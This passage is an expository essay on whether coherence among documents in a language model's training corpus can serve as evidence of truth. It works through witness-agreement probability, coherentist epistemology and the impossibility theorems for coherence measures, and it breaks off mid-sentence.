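# Whether coherence across a training corpus can be a reliable proxy for truth

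## What coherence is, and how a corpus resembles a body of testimony

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict text from a corpus, a body of documents that can run to trillions of words. A model with no other input gets almost everything it can represent about the world from what people wrote. Those people disagreed with one another, and some lied, many copied, and many wrote fiction. Developers can check only a small fraction of a model's answers against the facts, so several research groups have instead tried rewarding the model when its answers fit together. Whether that could make a model truthful depends on when reports that fit together deserve more belief than any of them would alone, a question philosophers took up long before language models existed.

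### Five things that go by the name

The word "coherence" covers at least five properties, and an argument that works for one of them can fail for another.

- Logical consistency: the statements can all be true at once. "The shop opened at nine" and "the owner has a dog" are consistent and have nothing to do with each other.
- Probabilistic coherence: a person's degrees of belief obey the axioms of probability. Someone who is 70% sure that it will rain tomorrow and 50% sure that it won't has broken them.
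- Mutual support: the statements make one another likelier. John was at the crime scene, he owns the type of gun the robber used, and he banked a large sum the next day.
- Agreement among repeated answers: a model answers the same question 20 times and gives the same answer in 18 of them.
- Mutual predictability, or compressibility: a reader who has seen some of the statements can guess the others, so a short description can stand in for the whole set. January's sunrise times allow a good guess at February's, while last month's lottery numbers are no help with this month's.

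Consistency is a weak requirement, since two statements can each be consistent with everything a person believes and still contradict each other. Most philosophers who write about coherence have meant something closer to mutual support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, A. C. Ewing required in 1934 that every member of a coherent set follow logically from the rest. This rules out the robbery story, since a man can own a gun and have a large bank balance and still have spent the evening at home. In 1946, C. I. Lewis replaced entailment with probability, so that a set is coherent if each statement becomes more probable when the others are assumed true. Philosophers have since proposed numerical measures of this kind of support, but they disagree about them. The same entry distinguishes mutual support from probabilistic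 coherence, which is a condition on a person's degrees of belief and can hold even when the beliefs are unrelated.

The 20 answers come from one model, so their agreement is closer to that of one witness asked 20 times than to agreement among 20 witnesses. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) argues that sampling many answers and keeping the most common one strengthens the model's internal convergence, but that an external check would need a signal the same process did not generate. Compressibility has a different weakness, since an almanac that puts every sunrise an hour late is as easy to compress as a correct one.

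Without a qualifier, "coherence" will mean how well a set of statements fit together, by agreeing, supporting or predicting one another.

### A sign of truth, or truth itself

Some philosophers have held that truth consists in coherence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* explains that, on this view, a statement is true because it fits together with a particular set of other statements. The encyclopedia uses "Jane Austen was hanged for murder" to illustrate an objection Bertrand Russell raised in 1907, which is that even a false statement coheres with some set of statements. Defenders reply that the set has to be one that people believe, and nobody believes a set that fits with the Austen statement.

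Brand Blanshard's 1939 argument for the coherence theory of truth bears more directly on language models. Blanshard started from the premise that coherence is our test of truth. If truth were correspondence to objective facts, a perfectly coherent set of beliefs might still fail to match them, and coherence would not be a test of truth. He concluded that truth cannot be correspondence. Nicholas Rescher replied that this argument needs the test to be infallible. A good but fallible test can give the wrong result, as when a smoke alarm sounds without a fire. Anyone who asks whether coherence is a reliable proxy for truth has already sided with Rescher, because a proxy can be wrong.

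Two old objections suggest how wrong a coherent set of statements can be. The first is that coherence is a relation among the statements themselves, so it is unclear how it could carry any information about the world outside. The second is that for every coherent set there is conceivably another, equally coherent, that contradicts it. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, remarks that a well-composed novel may be far more coherent than reality. But Olsson also has three dubious witnesses each tell one piece of the robbery story, and there the fit between the pieces does seem to be some evidence of truth, since they come from three people rather than a single author. Philosophers call a measure of coherence truth-conducive if a higher score always means a higher probability that the statements are true, other things equal. Nearly all the difficulty is in specifying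 which other things must be equal.

### What one report is worth, and what a second one adds

Probability theory makes the difference between the novel and the witnesses exact. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. Write A for the claim and E for a piece of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives the odds form of the theorem, which in the usual notation reads:

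odds(A given E) = odds(A) × P(E | A) / P(E | not A)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. When the evidence is a source's report that A, this ratio is the source's credibility.

Suppose the odds that John was at the scene start at 1 to 4. A witness would place John there with probability 0.6 if he was there and 0.2 if he wasn't, so the witness's credibility is 0.6/0.2, or 3. After the report the odds are 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%, so John was still more likely to be somewhere else. A witness who would place John there with probability 0.6 in either case has a credibility of 1, and that report leaves the odds unchanged, however confident it sounds.

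Now a second witness, with the same credibility, also places John at the scene. What the second report adds depends on how it came about. Two reports are conditionally independent if, once it is fixed whether A holds, one report tells us nothing further about the other. In symbols, with E₁ and E₂ for the two reports:

P(E₂ | E₁, A) = P(E₂ | A)  and  P(E₂ | E₁, not A) = P(E₂ | not A)

This requires only that nothing connects the reports except the event itself. Honest witnesses tend to agree because the same event caused what each of them says. If the condition holds, the credibilities multiply, and the odds that John was there rise from 3:4 to 9:4, a probability of about 69%. If the second witness just repeats the first, the second report will match whether or not John was there, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 43%. If the second witness copies half the time, then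 given the first report, the second names John with probability 0.8 if he was there and 0.6 if he wasn't. The likelihood ratio is then 4/3, which makes the odds even.

So the probability is 43%, 50% or 69%, even though the two statements are word for word the same in all three situations. No score computed from their content alone could distinguish the situations. A theorem about witnesses who tell the same story addresses how much independent agreement can raise a claim's probability, and whether it can raise it at all when each witness's credibility is exactly 1.

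### What next-word prediction rewards

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) defines a language model as a probability distribution over the next token, a word or piece of a word, given the tokens before it. Training runs through the corpus one passage at a time. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the token the author wrote, and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce it. A model that has been through only this stage is called a pretrained model. Later stages turn it into an assistant.

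The loss measures only how well a model predicts what the author wrote. For example, a corpus might follow "the capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" 70% of the time and "Sydney" 30% of the time, with nothing in the surrounding text to show which is coming. A model that predicts 70% and 30% has an average loss of 0.61. A model that gives the true answer a 99% probability has an average loss of 1.39, because its loss is so high on the documents that say "Sydney". Training will therefore move the second model's predictions toward the 70/30 split.

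Formal work on meaning makes the same separation. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) treats a corpus as text from speakers with many different beliefs, so it uses one symbol for how often a text should turn up in the corpus and another for the probability that the text is true. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) connects this separation to compression, writing that "models compress text, not reality." Minimizing the prediction loss also minimizes the length of the code needed to store the text, so a better predictor is a better compressor of that text.

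A model trained on a perfectly accurate corpus would still make errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove lower bounds on the rate at which pretrained models produce plausible falsehoods, even when the training data contain no errors. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, we should expect the pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthday facts wrong. No pattern links a stranger's birthday to anything else in the corpus, so coherence cannot help the model get it right.

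On most subjects, writers' true statements have a common cause, the world they describe, while their mistakes often have separate causes. If so, true statements should predict one another better than false ones do, and a model trained only to predict text might pick them out. This is the basis for hoping that coherence can indicate truth, but the argument is weaker where mistakes share a cause.

### Documents as witnesses

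*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026), a paper on how AI systems should weigh claims, distinguishes verification from testimony. Anyone can check a proof without knowing who wrote it, but a claim about last year's harvest is only as credible as its source. The paper classes most of what AI systems encounter as testimony. This suggests treating each document in a corpus as a witness that has some degree of credibility on each subject, and its claims as that witness's reports.

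Database researchers applied this picture literally before large language models existed. In the field of data fusion, programs collect the values that different websites give for the same item, such as a flight's departure time, and try to work out which is right. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) cites a finding that web sources gave conflicting values for 70% of data items even in domains like stocks and flights. Simple voting fails when sites copy, so the programs estimate each site's accuracy and the probability that one site copies another. *Data Fusion* (2015) explains that shared errors are the clue to copying. Two accurate sites will share many correct values even if neither copies the other, but a long list of identical false values is hard to explain without copying. In the experiments of *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (2015), most methods recovered the largest share of true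 values with nine sources. The share dropped sharply when the researchers then added low-quality copiers.

Training corpora also contain many copies. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of openly documented language models, describes a collection of 38.7 billion web documents that remained after filtering. Exact duplicates made up 67% of them, and removing these along with near-duplicates and repeated passages left 9.7 billion. The remaining documents are still not all independent sources, because the software matches wording, and a journalist who rewrites a press release in fresh words produces a new document from the same origin. Quotations can also survive deduplication. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes that repeated content often covers only part of a document, while most data pipelines look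 for duplicates among whole documents.

A court also knows how many people have testified, but the developers of a training corpus choose how often each document appears. After removing duplicates, the Olmo 3 team reintroduced some repetition, using a classifier to score each document for quality. In the report's example, the worst 40% of documents drop out and the best 5% appear seven times each. A well-written page may therefore count seven times toward the training loss, and an accurate but awkward one not at all. The team had sound engineering reasons for this, but the frequency of a claim in the final training mix partly reflects their decisions, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a count of the people who believed the claim.

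A judge can ask who a witness is before deciding whether to trust them. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) observes that a model in ordinary pretraining processes documents of every kind "as equivalent samples." To address this, the paper proposes putting each document's web address before its text for the first 90% of training. Its experiments show that the model learns more efficiently, but this does not establish that it becomes better at judging sources.

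A model can learn a lot about its sources without labels. Andreas built a toy encyclopedia in which one third of the authors believe a set of propositions A, one third believe a different set B, and the last third believe everything in both, contradictions included. Each article is an unsigned string of ten propositions by one author. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 such articles. A simple linear classifier could identify the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state after five tokens. When Andreas set that state to the average for type A, the network produced A-type propositions 89% of the time. The network had learned to tell the types of author apart, but it could not have learned which was right, because A and B have the same role in the encyclopedia.

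Real corpora contain hints about which sources are reliable, at least in style, but a model can recognize those hints without acting on them. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, gave models documents labeled with their sources, some of them fan fiction or anonymous rants, and told the models to ignore anything untrustworthy. When the only relevant document was unreliable, every model repeated its claims more than 35% of the time, although all of them could say correctly which sources were better. Performance generally fell when the good and bad sources were both news articles, written in similar styles. The numbers are dated, since the models are from 2025 or earlier, and they don't measure what happens in training, since the models read the documents in a prompt. Still, the results make it hard to assume that a model discounts an unreliable source just because it can recognize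 one.

Reynolds describes how a corpus can contain the equivalent of a bad group of witnesses, since dense propaganda can leave traces as persistent as those of a scientific literature built on measurement. Both bodies of text are large, and both are coherent when a model has only the text to go on. But scientists corrected theirs against instruments, while propagandists corrected theirs against what the audience would accept or the party required.

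In each case, then, the question is how much more probable it is that a set of statements would fit together as well as it does if the statements are true than if they are false. This is a likelihood ratio, and it applies whether the statements come from a corpus or from a model trained on it. A second question is what someone would have to know about where the statements came from to estimate this ratio.

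## Independent witnesses who tell the same story

In a 1946 book, C. I. Lewis defined coherence in terms of probability and illustrated its power with the example of several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report alone may do little to confirm the story, and the story may have been improbable from the start. Lewis still thought the witnesses' agreement could make it highly probable because, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "on any other hypothesis than that of truth-telling, this agreement is highly unlikely." A false witness has a very large number of stories to choose from, and Lewis compared a match between false witnesses to drawing the one white marble from a huge lot several times in a row.

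### A hundred suspects

Suppose a crime has 100 suspects, each equally likely to have committed it. Each witness has a 10% chance of knowing who did it. Witnesses who know name the culprit, and the others name one of the 100 suspects at random. The witnesses have not spoken to one another, and whether one knows is independent of whether another does.

The first witness names Smith. If Smith is guilty, the probability of this is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.109, because a witness who guesses may pick the right name by luck. If Smith is innocent, the witness can name Smith only by guessing, and the probability is 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.009. The witness's credibility is therefore 0.109/0.009, or about 12. The odds of Smith's guilt rise from 1:99 to about 12:99, a probability of 0.11, so Smith is still probably innocent.

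A second witness who also names Smith multiplies the odds by 12 again, bringing the probability to about 0.60. A third brings it to about 0.95, even though each witness names the wrong person 89% of the time.

Agreement between witnesses is informative because witnesses who are wrong rarely name the same person. In 10,000 crimes of this kind with two witnesses each, both witnesses would be wrong in about 7,900, but they would name the same innocent person in only about 80 of those. They would both name the culprit in about 119. So the witnesses would agree in about 199 cases, and they would be right in about 119 of them.

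Now suppose that none of the witnesses knows anything. Each names Smith with probability 0.01 whether or not Smith did it, so each has a credibility of exactly 1. In 10,000 crimes, two such witnesses would agree about 100 times, and they would be right in about one of those cases. The probability that Smith is guilty stays at 0.01 even if 20 of them name Smith.

### Whether agreement can start from nothing

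Lewis accepted that agreement cannot make reports credible if they have no credibility individually. He was mainly interested in memory, and he treated each memory as a report about the past. He wrote that no amount of fit among memories would make them credible without some initial presumption in favor of single memories. In a passage quoted in Roche's *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* (2010), Lewis added that the coherence of a novel or a daydream gives no support to its content, however detailed it is.

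Laurence BonJour replied in 1985 that Lewis's own example showed that "no antecedent degree of warrant or credibility is required." He argued that if the witnesses are independent, enough agreement will eventually leave truth-telling as the only available explanation, even if everyone knows the witnesses are habitual liars. BonJour was defending coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by how they fit together. If each belief needed some credibility of its own before coherence could help, justification would have a weak foundation outside coherence.

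Michael Huemer published a proof in 1997 that settles the dispute in Lewis's favor, at least on the usual reading of its terms. Let A be a claim, and let E₁ and E₂ be two witnesses' reports that A. The proof makes two assumptions. The reports are conditionally independent, and neither has any individual credibility:

P(A | E₁) = P(A)  and  P(A | E₂) = P(A)

1. If E₁ leaves the probability of A unchanged, its likelihood ratio must be 1, so P(E₁ | A) = P(E₁ | not A). The same goes for E₂.
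2. Conditional independence means that the probabilities multiply, so P(E₁, E₂ | A) = P(E₁ | A) × P(E₂ | A), and likewise if A is false.
3. By step 1, the two products are equal. The pair of reports therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and P(A | E₁, E₂) = P(A).

If reports are conditionally independent, each multiplies the odds of the claim by some factor. Credible reports reinforce one another because each factor is above 1. Reports with no credibility have a factor of 1, so adding more of them leaves the odds unchanged. Without conditional independence, two reports that each support a claim can together give it no support, or even count against it.

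Olsson extended the proof to reports that fit together without saying the same thing. In his example, Helen says that Robert has a gun and Peter says that Robert is a professional criminal. The two claims support each other, since criminals are likelier than most people to own guns. But if neither witness's report depends on the facts, this pair of reports is equally probable whether both claims are true, both are false, or only one is true. The probability that both are true stays where it was. (Whether a more coherent set of credible reports is always more probable than a less coherent one is a separate question, with impossibility theorems of its own.)

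As Olsson points out, conditionally independent reports can still make each other more likely. In the case with 100 suspects, the chance that the second witness names Smith rises from 1% to about 2% once the first has named him.

### Room for error

Agreement among the same witnesses is much weaker evidence when the question is whether the back door was locked. Suppose the probability is 0.5 beforehand, and each witness again has a 10% chance of knowing and otherwise tosses a coin. A witness says "locked" with probability 0.55 if it was locked and 0.45 if it wasn't, so the credibility is only 1.2. Three witnesses who all say "locked" raise the probability to about 0.65, and reaching 0.95 would take 15.

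What has changed is how easily mistaken witnesses can agree by accident. Two people who guess among 100 suspects match once in 100 times, while two who guess the answer to a yes-or-no question match half the time. If k is the chance that a witness knows and n is the number of equally likely answers, the credibility of one report is 1 + kn/(1 − k), so it grows in proportion to n. With k at 0.1, the probability that the reported answer is right comes out as follows:

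| Possible answers | Credibility of one report | After one report | After two that agree | After three that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 12.1 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 112.1 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.999 |

More possible answers make a single witness less likely to be right, but they make agreement among three much more convincing.

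Part of the argument between Lewis and BonJour turns on this, according to van Cleve, in *Why Coherence Is not Enough*. George Boole had worked out a formula for two witnesses who each tell the truth with probability p. If they agree, they are right with probability p²/(p² + (1 − p)²). For witnesses who are right 10.9% of the time, this gives 0.015, so their agreement would count heavily against what they said. But Boole assumed that there were only two possible answers. Huemer's formula allows for n of them:

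(n − 1)p² / ((n − 1)p² + (1 − p)²)

With 100 possible answers, the same two witnesses are right with probability 0.60. A witness is useful only if they do better than chance, which is 1/n with n possible answers and can be far below one half. Van Cleve takes Lewis to have required that each memory be more probable than not. If so, BonJour was right that Lewis required too much.

A long list of possible answers helps only if the mistakes are spread across it. Suppose that one of the 100 suspects, Jones, is notorious, and that witnesses who don't know who is guilty name him half the time. A witness now names Jones with probability 0.55 if he is guilty and 0.45 otherwise, as in the question about the door. If three witnesses name him, the probability that he is guilty rises from 0.01 to only 0.018. The witnesses tend to make the same mistake, even though nobody has copied anyone and their reports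 are still conditionally independent.

How strongly agreement between documents in a corpus supports a claim depends on the kind of claim. A writer can get a date wrong in hundreds of ways, so two independent documents that give the same date are good evidence for it, unless a particular wrong date is popular. A "true" or "false" label can be wrong in only one way, so agreement on labels is much weaker evidence.

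### Replies on BonJour's behalf

In the proof, a report lacks credibility if it leaves the probability of the claim unchanged. Roche thinks BonJour meant instead that a report lacks credibility if the claim is no more likely to be true than false after the report, so its probability is 0.5. The two definitions are very different when there are 100 suspects. A report that raised the probability of Smith's guilt from 0.01 to 0.5 would have a credibility of 99, and two such reports would raise it to 0.99.

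This reading also explains the case of the habitual liars. Suppose each witness names the culprit one time in five and a randomly chosen innocent suspect the other four times. The witnesses usually lie, but when two of them independently name the same suspect, they are right with probability 0.86. This does not hold for witnesses who never tell the truth, because anyone they accuse must be innocent.

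Roche's distinction also helps explain why the theorem can seem wrong, since it is easy to confuse a witness we know nothing about with one who has no credibility. If a witness is as likely to be a truth-teller as a liar, and a liar could name any of the 99 wrong suspects, the witness's report already raises the probability of Smith's guilt to 0.5. The witness would have no credibility in the theorem's sense only if they were 99 times as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller. Roche argues that coherentists need coherence to work only when we don't know how reliable our beliefs are, and it can work under that condition.

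Olsson answers that the reports are then credible before anyone compares them, which BonJour had denied. Roche replies that credibility in this sense differs from justification. He adapts BonJour's example of Norman, a reliable clairvoyant with no reason to think he is one, who believes that the President is in New York. Norman's belief makes it more likely that the President is there, but a coherentist can still say that Norman isn't justified in holding it. This may rescue coherentism as a theory of justification. But Lewis's condition still applies for someone who only wants to know whether the reports are true, since each report must be at least slightly more likely to be made if it is true than if it is false.

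Huemer later came to doubt his own proof. Huemer (2011), in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, argues that coherentists can reject conditional independence, because its purpose was only to exclude cases like copying. A weaker condition would do that:

P(E₂ | E₁, A) > P(E₂ | E₁, not A)

That is, once the first witness has reported A, the second is more likely to agree if A is true than if it is false. Suppose that each of two witnesses names Smith with probability 0.01 whether or not Smith is guilty. If Smith is innocent, they do so independently, but if Smith is guilty, either both name Smith or neither does. One report alone is no evidence of guilt. But both witnesses name Smith with probability 0.01 if Smith is guilty and 0.0001 if not, so two reports raise the probability of guilt from 0.01 to about 0.50. Oddly, this example meets Lewis's own definition of independence, which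 covered only the case where the story is false.

In the same example, the probability that neither witness names Smith is 0.99 if Smith is guilty and about 0.98 if not, so their joint silence is slight evidence of guilt. Huemer found this unacceptable, so he also changed the other assumption. Under the new version, a single report is worthless if it leaves the probability of A unchanged when the second witness does not agree, so that P(A | E₁, not E₂) = P(A).

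Huemer's new conditions guarantee that agreement raises the probability of A, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that he showed only that they are compatible with this. Given the second condition, the first is mathematically equivalent to saying that agreement raises the probability of A. So the conditions assume that agreement favors the truth without explaining why it should. They also bring back the credibility they were meant to do without, because hearing the first witness name Smith already raises the probability that Smith is guilty, before we know what the second will say. Huemer still finds coherentism implausible.

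*Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (Duddy, 2013) shows that the theorem does not apply when testimonies agree on incidental details. Suppose two witnesses are each 99 times more likely to be liars than truth-tellers, so that neither report alone is evidence about Smith. Both name Smith, and both give the same last two digits of the getaway car's license plate. Truth-tellers would give the right digits, but liars who invented them would match only once in 100 times. Each report is still some evidence for the whole story, name and digits together, so their agreement raises the probability of Smith's guilt from 0.01 to about 0.50.

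Poston (2021), in *Coherence & Confirmation*, accepts the theorem but thinks philosophers have drawn the wrong lesson from it. He concludes that coherence can change how strongly a single report counts as evidence. One night, for example, he noticed a strange shadow in his young son's bedroom. A day later the boy said something like "snake," and a few days after that his six-year-old daughter, at play, said "Oh, it's a snake." Poston had dismissed the first two events and would have dismissed the third by itself, but the three together made him search the room, where he found a snake.

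Under ordinary probability theory, agreement between witnesses makes them more credible, as long as they have some chance of knowing who is guilty. When the first witness names Smith, the chance that this witness knows is still 10%. It rises to 55% when a second witness agrees and to 87% when a third does. The effect can be stronger if the witnesses are reliable or unreliable together, as in a model of Olsson's that Poston describes. If there is a 10% chance that both know and a 90% chance that both are guessing, two matching reports raise the probability of Smith's guilt to 92%, compared with 60% when each witness's reliability is independent of the other's.

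Agreement can't give witnesses credibility if we start out certain that they are guessing, because Bayes' theorem never moves a probability away from zero. Poston proposes that agreement can sometimes make it rational to replace our starting probabilities. He compares this to someone who assumes a coin is fair and then sees 723 heads in 1,000 tosses. This seems sensible, but it gives up the assumption that the witnesses have no credibility. He also tries adding a separate statement that the evidence is coherent, but acknowledges that his conditions then allow agreement to lower the probability as well as raise it.

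Poston's companion paper, *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence* (2021), uses a model of explanation developed by the philosopher Paul Thagard in place of probabilities. The model links each hypothesis to whatever it helps explain and marks which hypotheses conflict. The best set of hypotheses is the one that respects the most links and conflicts. With a single report, "the witness is truthful" and "the witness is misleading" both score 2, so neither is better supported. With two matching reports from witnesses whom nobody has seen in contact, the hypothesis that both are truthful and independent scores 12. This is the pattern BonJour described, in which one report shows nothing but two matching reports show a good deal.

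By the same count, however, the hypothesis that both witnesses are misleading and colluding scores 11. The honest pair scores one point more only because nobody saw the witnesses in contact, which independence explains and collusion does not. The scores also don't depend on the number of suspects, so unless someone adds weights for it, the result would be the same for a yes-or-no question, where two guessers agree half the time.

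## Comparing more and less coherent sets of reports: the impossibility theorems

When independent witnesses tell the same story, their agreement makes it more probable, provided each of them has some credibility. But two theorems from the early 2000s show that no useful numerical measure of coherence can guarantee that, when two groups of witnesses are equally credible, the more coherent set of reports is more likely to be true. Philosophers still disagree about how much of the intuition that better-fitting reports are likelier to be true can be defended.

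### Tweety

In 1994, Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued that coherence is not truth-conducive, because a more coherent set of statements can be less likely to be true. They used a detective story, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simpler example. Jane says that Tweety is a bird, and Carl says that Tweety cannot fly. These statements fit badly, since most birds fly. Then Rick says that Tweety is a penguin, which explains how Jane and Carl could both be right. The three statements together are more coherent than the first two, but they are less likely to all be true, because Tweety could be a flightless bird without being a penguin.

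Their argument compares the statements as if nobody had reported them. Once Rick has spoken, the probabilities should take into account three reports instead of two. Luc Bovens and Olsson showed in 2002 that the larger set can then be more probable than the smaller one.

For example, suppose Tweety is one of 100 animals in a zoo, which has one penguin, one ostrich, 49 birds that fly and 49 mammals that don't. Each witness has a credibility of 10, and each report depends only on whether that witness's own statement is true. Before any reports, the probability that Tweety is a flightless bird is 0.02, and the probability that Tweety is a penguin is 0.01. If Tweety is a flying bird or a mammal, either Carl or Jane is wrong, so after their reports each of those 98 animals counts for a tenth as much as the penguin or the ostrich. The probability that both statements are true is then 2/(2 + 9.8),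 or 0.17. After Rick's report, one witness is wrong if Tweety is the ostrich, and two are wrong if Tweety is any of the other 98 animals. The ostrich therefore counts for a tenth as much as the penguin, and each of the 98 for a hundredth as much. The probability that all three statements are true is 1/(1 + 0.1 + 0.98), or 0.48.

The more coherent set is now far more probable. But if each witness has a credibility of only 1.5, the probability after the reports is 0.030 for the two statements and 0.022 for the three. Which set is more probable therefore depends on the witnesses' credibility, even though their credibility doesn't affect how well the statements fit together.

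### Two ways to score coherence

The simplest measure of a set's coherence is the probability that all its statements are true. *The Impossibility of Coherence* (Olsson 2005) rejects this measure with a counterexample. Two witnesses both say that Steve committed a crime, while two others say that the culprit was "Steve, Martin or David" and "Steve, John or James." In each pair, both statements are true exactly when Steve did it, so the pairs have the same joint probability, but only the first two witnesses fully agree.

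Two better-known measures divide the joint probability by something else. David Glass and Olsson independently proposed one of them, and Tomoji Shogenji proposed the other:

Glass–Olsson: P(A and B) / P(A or B)

Shogenji: P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

The Glass–Olsson measure of how well two statements cohere is the probability that both are true given that at least one is. It runs from 0 to 1. The Shogenji measure divides the probability that both are true by what that probability would be if the statements were independent. Independent statements therefore score 1, and there is no upper limit. Both measures extend directly to larger sets of statements.

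Suppose there are 100 equally likely suspects, and two witnesses accuse Smith. In a second case, both say that the culprit was Smith, Jones or Brown. The Glass–Olsson score is 1 in each case, because the witnesses agree completely. The Shogenji score is 100 in the first case and about 33 in the second. Olsson suggests that the Glass–Olsson measure captures how far statements agree, while the Shogenji measure captures how striking their agreement is.

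The measures can also rank two sets in opposite orders of coherence. When Rick adds that Tweety is a penguin, the Shogenji score rises from 0.08 to 3.8, but the Glass–Olsson score falls from 0.02 to 0.01. Adding a statement to a set can never raise its Glass–Olsson score, which Hartmann and Trpin (2023), in *Why Coherence Matters*, consider perhaps the most serious problem with that measure. Philosophers have proposed many other measures but have not reached a consensus. The impossibility theorems cover every measure that uses only the probabilities of the statements, so they do not depend on choosing one.

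### Sets that change places

Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, consider witnesses who each report a different statement. Each report depends only on whether its own statement is true, and all the witnesses are equally credible. Bovens and Hartmann define the witnesses' reliability, r, as 1 minus 1/credibility, so a credibility of 2 gives an r of 0.5 and a credibility of 10 gives 0.9.

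Let aᵢ be the probability, before any reports, that exactly i of the n statements are false. A witness is less likely to make a report if it is false, by a factor of 1 − r. If i statements are false, the probability of hearing all n reports is therefore (1 − r)ⁱ times what it would be if every statement were true. Bayes' theorem then gives:

P(all true | reports) = a₀ / (a₀ + a₁(1 − r) + a₂(1 − r)² + … + aₙ(1 − r)ⁿ)

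Bovens and Hartmann apply this formula to two sets of three statements, which we can call S and T. Each has a probability of 0.05 of being entirely true before the reports. They differ in how the remaining probability is spread:

| Set | All true | One false | Two false | All false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| T | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

When r is 0.9, the probability that all three statements are true is 0.05/0.0816 = 0.61 for S and 0.05/0.0771 = 0.65 for T. When r is 0.5, it is 0.05/0.294 = 0.17 for S and 0.05/0.331 = 0.15 for T. So T is more likely than S if the witnesses are good, but less likely if they are poor. The order reverses at a credibility of 5, where both sets have a probability of 0.42.

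Good witnesses seldom make more than one mistake, so the main danger is that exactly one statement is false, which is more probable in S. Poor witnesses can easily make two mistakes, and T has a prior probability of 0.70 that exactly two statements are false.

A coherence measure depends only on the statements, so its scores for S and T don't change with the quality of the witnesses. If it ranks S higher, the ranking is wrong when the witnesses are good, and if it ranks T higher, the ranking is wrong when they are poor. The witnesses here are independent and equally credible, and the two sets are equally probable beforehand, which is about as favorable to coherence as conditions can be.

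When the sets being compared have the same prior joint probability, the problem first appears with sets of three statements. Between two such pairs, the one with the smaller chance of exactly one falsehood is likelier to be true at every level of reliability, and Bovens and Hartmann note that the existing measures all rank these pairs correctly. If the joint probabilities differ, however, the pair that is likelier to be true at one level of reliability can be less likely at another.

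Olsson found a gap in the argument. A measure could give S and T the same score and so rank neither above the other. But avoiding mistakes this way forces many other ties. Suppose a third set, W, has probabilities of 0.05, 0.31, 0.10 and 0.54 for zero, one, two and three falsehoods. W is less likely to be true than S at every level of reliability, because it has a slightly higher chance of one falsehood and a lower chance of three. But whether W or T is likelier depends on reliability, so they must also have the same score. S and W then tie, even though S is always likelier. Chains of ties like this connect all sets of three with the same joint probability, apart from two extremes. (In one extreme the statements are all true or all false, and in the other exactly one is false whenever they are not all true.) The measure would never rank a less probable set higher, but it would give almost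 all of these sets the same score.

Bovens and Hartmann prefer to give up the assumption that we can always say which of two sets is more coherent. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* describes a partial ordering that does not depend on how reliable the sources are, but leaves some pairs of sets unranked. A program that has to choose between two unranked sets of answers would need another way to decide.

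### Two witnesses, one claim

Olsson's own theorem concerns two witnesses who say exactly the same thing. As in the earlier example of 100 suspects, each witness knows the truth with probability k and otherwise guesses. A guesser makes the accusation with a probability equal to its prior probability, h. If both witnesses accuse the same suspect, the probability that they are right is:

(h + k(1 − h))² / (h + k²(1 − h))

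Adding suspects lowers h but also makes accidental agreement rarer. Which effect is stronger depends on how likely the witnesses are to know, and the probability is lowest when h equals k/(1 + k). After two matching accusations, the probability of guilt is:

| Chance that each witness knows | 4 suspects | 10 suspects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.93 |

When two statements are identical, their coherence score can depend only on h. The Shogenji score is 4 with four suspects and 10 with ten, so it ranks these cases correctly if k is 0.5 and incorrectly if k is 0.1. A measure with the opposite ranking would be wrong if k is 0.5. Olsson proves that a truth-conducive measure has to give the same score to every case of two witnesses in full agreement. The Glass–Olsson measure gives every such case a score of 1, so the theorem does not refute it, but the measure cannot distinguish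 between these cases.

The two theorems hold different things fixed. Bovens and Hartmann fix the joint probability of the statements and the credibility of the witnesses. Olsson fixes the chance that a witness knows but lets the prior probability vary, because he considers it too closely tied to coherence to count as one of the "other things" that must be equal. Bovens and Hartmann's restriction would leave nothing to compare in his theorem, since h would be the same in both cases. Witnesses in Olsson's model also become more or less trustworthy as reports come in, while their credibility in Bovens and Hartmann's model stays fixed. Olsson considers the results logically unrelated, so an objection to one may not apply to the other.

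His result also depends on how we define equally reliable witnesses. If k is 0.1, a witness who picks out one of four suspects has a credibility of 1.4, and one who picks out one of ten has a credibility of 2.1. If we held credibility equal instead, the accusation with the higher prior probability would always remain more likely, and the reversal would disappear.

### Holding other things equal

Meijs and Douven (2007), in *On the alleged impossibility of coherence*, use this kind of dependence to resist both theorems. They point out that reliability has several plausible definitions, and that Meijs had found one on which sets with the same joint probability never change places. They acknowledge that this doesn't make it a satisfactory definition. They also question what Bovens and Hartmann hold equal, using these two sets of statements:

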